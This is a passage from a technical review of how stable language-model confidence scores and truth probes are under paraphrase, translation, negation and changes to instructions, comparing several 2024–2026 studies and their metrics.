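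- Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation across sampled answers with the same meaning, with the prompt fixed.
- Sensitivity is the average size of the gap between two score differences: the typical difference between answers with different meanings and the typical difference between answers with the same meaning.

To test robustness, the researchers used ten instructions, such as "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer for the question without explanation". The question stayed the same, so this evidence is related to the 2024 experiment but does not repeat it. They excluded instructions that changed the meaning of the model's answer, keeping 64% of the instructions on PopQA and 88% on TriviaQA.

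The table gives averages across models for six of the methods. The answer probe is an Azaria and Mitchell probe on the answer's last token, and the question probe is a linear probe on the question's last token. P(True) again means the prompting method.

| Method | SciQ AUROC | SciQ robustness | SciQ sensitivity | PopQA AUROC | PopQA robustness | PopQA sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probe | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
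| Question probe | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Sequence probability of the answer | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Same, rescaled with labelled examples | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| P(True) prompting | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The answer probe had the best AUROC of all ten methods on SciQ and PopQA, but not on TriviaQA. It was the least robust method on all four datasets, with robustness scores of 0.87 and 0.86 on the two other than SciQ and PopQA.

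A robustness of 0.89 means an average standard deviation of 0.11, which still allows large changes in score. That average could come from modest changes on every question, or from 22% of questions having scores split evenly between 0 and 1 while the rest do not change. Xia and colleagues prove that the standard deviation of a set of scores is at most half the gap between the highest and lowest. An average of 0.11 therefore requires a gap of at least 0.22 on at least one question.

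A method that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly robust but useless, so high robustness alone doesn't make a method good. Rescaling sequence probability squeezed its scores into a narrower range, which raised its robustness on SciQ from 0.94 to 0.99 without changing its AUROC. The answer probe's low robustness may come partly from its scores being spread widely between 0 and 1. The question probe never uses the answer, so it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score and had a sensitivity of 0.

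Confidence scores can be much less stable on a single question than on average. For a trivia question whose answer was titanium, Mistral 123B gave an equivalent answer under all ten instructions, but the answer probe's scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.98, and only three were above 0.5. Verbalized confidence was 1 under five instructions and 0 under the other five. On another question, P(True) prompting split in the same way, while the answer probe stayed at 0.98 or above.

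Verbalized confidence also had a high average robustness in large part because the test changed the instruction for answering but not the request for a confidence level. When the researchers varied that request, using different scales, key words or verbal categories such as "Highly Likely", the average fell from 0.986 to 0.913. This is consistent with other evidence that verbalized confidence depends on how one asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues found that scores barely correlated across prompt formats, and Meyer and colleagues found that 4% to 9% of answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8 when only the request changed.

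The stability measure is closer to the 2024 paraphrase experiment because it compares different wordings of the same answer. The answer probe scored between 0.89 and 0.95, again among the lowest. When Llama 70B was asked which lens is thicker at its edges, the probe gave "Concave" a score of 1.00 and "Concave lens" 0.07. Xia and colleagues suspect this happens because the probe relies on the final token, which differs between the two answers.

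## Whether the instability lies in the probe or in the model's knowledge

Mahaut and colleagues attribute the unstable scores to the language model. They reason that a model can store a fact in its weights separately from the sentences it learned the fact from, and that its confidence in such a fact should be the same in every wording. Because the probe's scores often change with the wording, they conclude that models do not always separate facts from wording, and they call for training methods that teach them to.

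A probe is trained separately from the model and has flaws of its own, so its score could change for reasons unrelated to how the model stores facts.

### Rival explanations

The probe's training data may have been too narrow. The data contained only English sentences made from templates, so the probe had little opportunity to learn which differences in wording to ignore. The hidden states for "Michie Mee makes a living as an actress" may contain as much information about truth as those for the templated version, but in a slightly different form. If so, a new probe trained on varied wordings would give stable scores without any change to the language model.

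The probe's output scale may also exaggerate small differences. A probe usually computes an unbounded number, called a logit, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Training can push logits far from zero. Suppose four wordings of a fact have a logit of 4 and four have a logit of −4. Their scores are 0.98 and 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.52. Dividing every logit by four would leave the ranking unchanged, but the scores would become 0.73 and 0.27 and the standard deviation would fall to 0.25. The scores would still fall on both sides of 0.5, so the output scale can explain the size of the changes but not the reversals.

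A third possibility is that some paraphrases changed the meaning, as the "metropolis" version of the Louis Renault question arguably does. If so, stricter checks on the paraphrases should remove much of the instability. But a standard deviation above 0.5 would require at least three of the eight paraphrases to be flawed. Flawed paraphrases could therefore explain many moderate changes but probably few of the largest ones.

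The 2024 experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each would make scores vary between wordings. The researchers trained each probe on one wording per fact and reported only the spread of its final scores. They did not train a second probe on varied wordings, compare logits or repeat the analysis with paraphrases checked by hand.

Differences between models are weak evidence about where the instability lies. The probes for Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B Instruct were trained on the same sentences, yet Mistral's scores were the most stable and Falcon's the least, so the templates alone can't explain the difference. But the Falcon probe also had the lowest reported AUPRC on the original statements, so it may just have been a worse probe.

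### Probes trained on altered statements

The most direct test is to train and test the probe on the same kind of wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by altering whole datasets and training new probes on the altered versions. If a probe trained on altered statements still can't separate the true ones from the false, unfamiliar wording at test time is not the reason. The researchers take such a failure as evidence that the model's own representation of the facts is fragile.

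The researchers tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They used four datasets, including True-False, which is Azaria and Mitchell's collection of true and false statements. For the other three, MMLU (exam questions), OpenBookQA (science questions) and TruthfulQA, they joined each question to a right or wrong answer. They compared three methods: the Azaria and Mitchell probe, a linear probe, and a prompting method they call P(True), which compares the probabilities of "true" and "false" after six worked examples.

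The alterations were typos and stray punctuation in increasing amounts, inverted word order in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, machine translation into French and Spanish, and negation. The researchers measured how unfamiliar each version was to a model using perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of the sequence probability score described earlier. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, perplexity closely tracked how often the statements' word sequences occurred in that data.

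The researchers then plotted each version of a dataset as a point, with average perplexity on the horizontal axis and the probe's AUROC on the vertical axis. They fitted a straight line through the points and reported its standardized slope. A slope of zero means the probe separates true from false statements equally well as they become less familiar, and a more negative slope means a faster decline.

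On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The slopes were −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the Azaria and Mitchell probe and −0.64 for prompting. Prompting involves no trained probe, so its decline must have another cause.

Across models, the slope for the Azaria and Mitchell probe ranged from −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. With a single predictor, a fully standardized slope equals the correlation and can't be below −1, so these slopes must be on some other scale. The slope for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with this probe is −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another. The slopes are therefore useful for comparisons within one analysis, but they don't show how much AUROC a model loses.

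It is also unclear whether the largest Llama model has the most fragile knowledge. With prompting instead of a probe, robustness improved slightly with model size. Larger models have longer hidden states, which give a probe more parameters to fit with the same labelled examples, so part of the 70B model's steep slope may come from the probe.

Knowing an answer did not make its representation more robust. On the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, AUROC was higher but declined at least as fast (a slope of −0.67, against −0.53 for all questions). AUROC held up well in sociology and marketing, but in high school world history it started high and fell sharply. Subjects with more familiar wording were not consistently more robust, which suggests that more training text on a subject may not solve the problem.

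The main limitation, which Haller and colleagues acknowledge, is that some of the alterations are unnatural. Users make typos, but few write like Yoda or scatter punctuation through a sentence. Typos can also destroy information. If a misspelling makes a name unrecognizable, a model may fail to judge the statement even though it has learned the fact.

Haller and colleagues' test also measures how well true and false statements separate within each altered version, whereas the 2024 test measures whether one fact gets the same score in two versions. In the 2024 study, AUPRC hardly changed on natural paraphrases, even though the probes had not been trained on any, so most of the information about truth must have survived ordinary rewording. The decline that Haller and colleagues found under harsher changes supports the view that models depend on surface form, but it doesn't directly explain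 why two ordinary wordings of one fact received different scores.

The two studies conflict most on translation. For Llama 3.1 8B on the True-False statements, typos, punctuation and inverted word order lowered AUROC roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered AUROC more, though it did not measurably raise perplexity. The 2024 probes transferred fairly well to French without being trained on French, even though this should have been the harder test.

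Several differences could account for this. The 2024 probes were trained on 54,000 statements, about nine times as many as in the whole True-False dataset. The two teams also used different models and translation software. Both found some loss, and they disagree mainly about its size. Perplexity comparisons across languages are also questionable, because a model may split French words into more tokens, and the later pieces of a word are often easy to predict.

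### Two conflicting paraphrase tests

Two of the 2026 studies mentioned earlier tested a fixed probe on reworded text and got opposite results, though their tests have little in common. The probe that Cho and colleagues tested did almost as well on reworded answers as on the originals, while the "honesty direction" in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* did little better than chance on paraphrased questions.

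| | Reworded answers | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe separates | Correct and incorrect answers | A model fine-tuned on correct answers and one fine-tuned on wrong answers |
| What changes | A short phrase before the answer | The words or structure of the question |
| What the probe uses | Hidden state of the last token | Average hidden state over all tokens |
| AUROC, original wording | 0.94 | At least 0.9997 |
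| AUROC, new wording | 0.926 | 0.52 to 0.59 |

Cho and colleagues barely changed the wording across their five versions of each answer. One was the original, and the other four added "The answer is:", "To be precise,", "In other words," or "Simply put," to the start. The question and the end of the answer, where the probe takes its input, stayed the same. The result shows that introductory phrases don't affect the probe's output, but it is little evidence about paraphrases that reword the statement itself.

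The same researchers found a much larger drop when they tested their detector on answers the model generated instead of answers they supplied. Its AUROC on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA fell from 0.957 to 0.688.

The fine-tuning study used real paraphrases of 106 questions, but its labels don't directly mark truth. The researcher fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and trained the probe to tell the versions apart. The probe could do this without using any representation of truth. In a control experiment, probes also distinguished two versions fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty, with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. Fine-tuning evidently leaves its own trace, though the direction of this trace overlapped little with the "honesty direction".

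The drop is also odd because the original direction worked on MMLU, which has entirely different questions, with an AUROC above 0.99 for four of the five models. A direction that depended on the wording of the training questions should have failed there too. Another possible explanation, based on the study's list of limitations, is that the researcher lost the original computing environment and may have used different settings to fine-tune the models for the paraphrase test. If the probe had learned traces specific to the first set of models, it could have failed on the second set whatever the wording. The researcher could have checked this by testing the original questions on the second set, but compared the paraphrase scores with the main results instead. The near-chance scores are therefore weak evidence about how truth probes respond to paraphrases.

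### Negation

Negation helps to separate a probe's failures from the model's, although it isn't a paraphrase because it reverses a statement's truth. Haller and colleagues report that Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed even on negated versions of their training statements. A probe might fail this way if it had learned which subjects and objects belong together. It would correctly give "Paris is in France" a high score, but it would also give "Paris is not in France" a high score.

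Haller and colleagues reply that the instability comes from the trained probe. When they trained the Azaria and Mitchell probe on negated statements, its AUROC did not fall, so the hidden states still contained enough information to separate true statements from false ones.

This doesn't prove that the model represents truth in the same way in both forms. If every statement in a dataset is negated, a probe can do well by using the same shortcut with the labels reversed, learning that a matching pair, such as Paris and France, makes the statement false. A stricter test would mix positive and negated statements in both training and testing, so that the probe couldn't rely on matching pairs alone.

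### When the model's answer changes too

Paraphrasing a statement doesn't change whether it is true, so an ideal P(True) score should stay the same. But P(I know) should fall if rewording a question changes the model's answer from right to wrong.

In paraphrase data from Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly in their original wording, but only 25.0% correctly in every wording, so about a third of its correct answers depended on the wording. For GPT-4o, the figures were 19.8% and 7.6%.

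Of the questions that GPT-4.1 first got right, 11.3% no longer had a correct answer as their most common result across wordings. Of the rest, 7.2% became correct by this measure, so overall accuracy again hardly changed (38.4% by the most common result). Some of the changes were between answering and declining to answer, but a refusal also counts as a failure for P(I know).

Flawed paraphrases may account for part of the drop to 25.0%. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check on 96.9% of SimpleQA pairs. If the remaining 3.1% were flawed and each question had eight paraphrases, about 22% of questions would have at least one bad paraphrase. However, one bad paraphrase rarely changes a question's most common result. In a stricter check on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, two language models had to agree that each paraphrase was equivalent to the original question. The share of questions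 whose most common result differed from the result for the original wording stayed at about 12.7% for GPT-3.5 and fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1.

These results are the best evidence that some of the instability comes from the model, because they don't involve a probe. Faghih and colleagues argue that a model that answers correctly in at least one wording probably has the knowledge but can't retrieve it consistently. Alternatively, the model may be uncertain. If two answers have almost the same probability, a small change in wording can reverse their order and make greedy decoding give a different answer.

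How much P(I know) should change under paraphrase therefore depends on what the probe is trained to predict. When two answers are nearly tied, rewording the question can switch the single greedy answer, the target used in 2024, from right to wrong. It would only slightly change the share of correct answers among many samples, the target Kadavath and colleagues used. In either case, a fair test would compare the probe's score for each wording with the model's answers to that wording. Only changes in the score that don't match changes in the answers would count against the probe.

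### Possible remedies

If narrow training data is the problem, the obvious remedy is to train the probe on several wordings of each fact. None of the studies discussed here did this with natural paraphrases and then measured the spread of scores for single facts. Haller and colleagues trained separately on each altered version. Joint training on several datasets helped in some studies, but it addresses transfer to new datasets rather than stability across wordings. Training on paraphrases would also help identify the cause of the instability. If scores for new facts in new wordings became stable, the original probe was probably the cause. If they stayed unstable, the model's hidden states would be a more likely cause.

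The other remedy is to average scores over paraphrases. The multiple-choice work described earlier tested this to some extent, but none of these studies tried it on probes.

Faghih and colleagues tried to improve the answers themselves by having the model write several paraphrases of a question and then answer with all of them in context. On part of SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, including GPT-4.1 (from 39.4% to 41.8%). But some models mainly attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell.

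Letting a model reason at length before answering made results more consistent on average across the four benchmarks, but not reliably on factual questions. With reasoning, the share of questions for which Qwen3 32B's most common result differed from the original result fell from 6.2% to 2.1% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, but rose from 15.0% to 20.5% on the factual benchmark SimpleQA.
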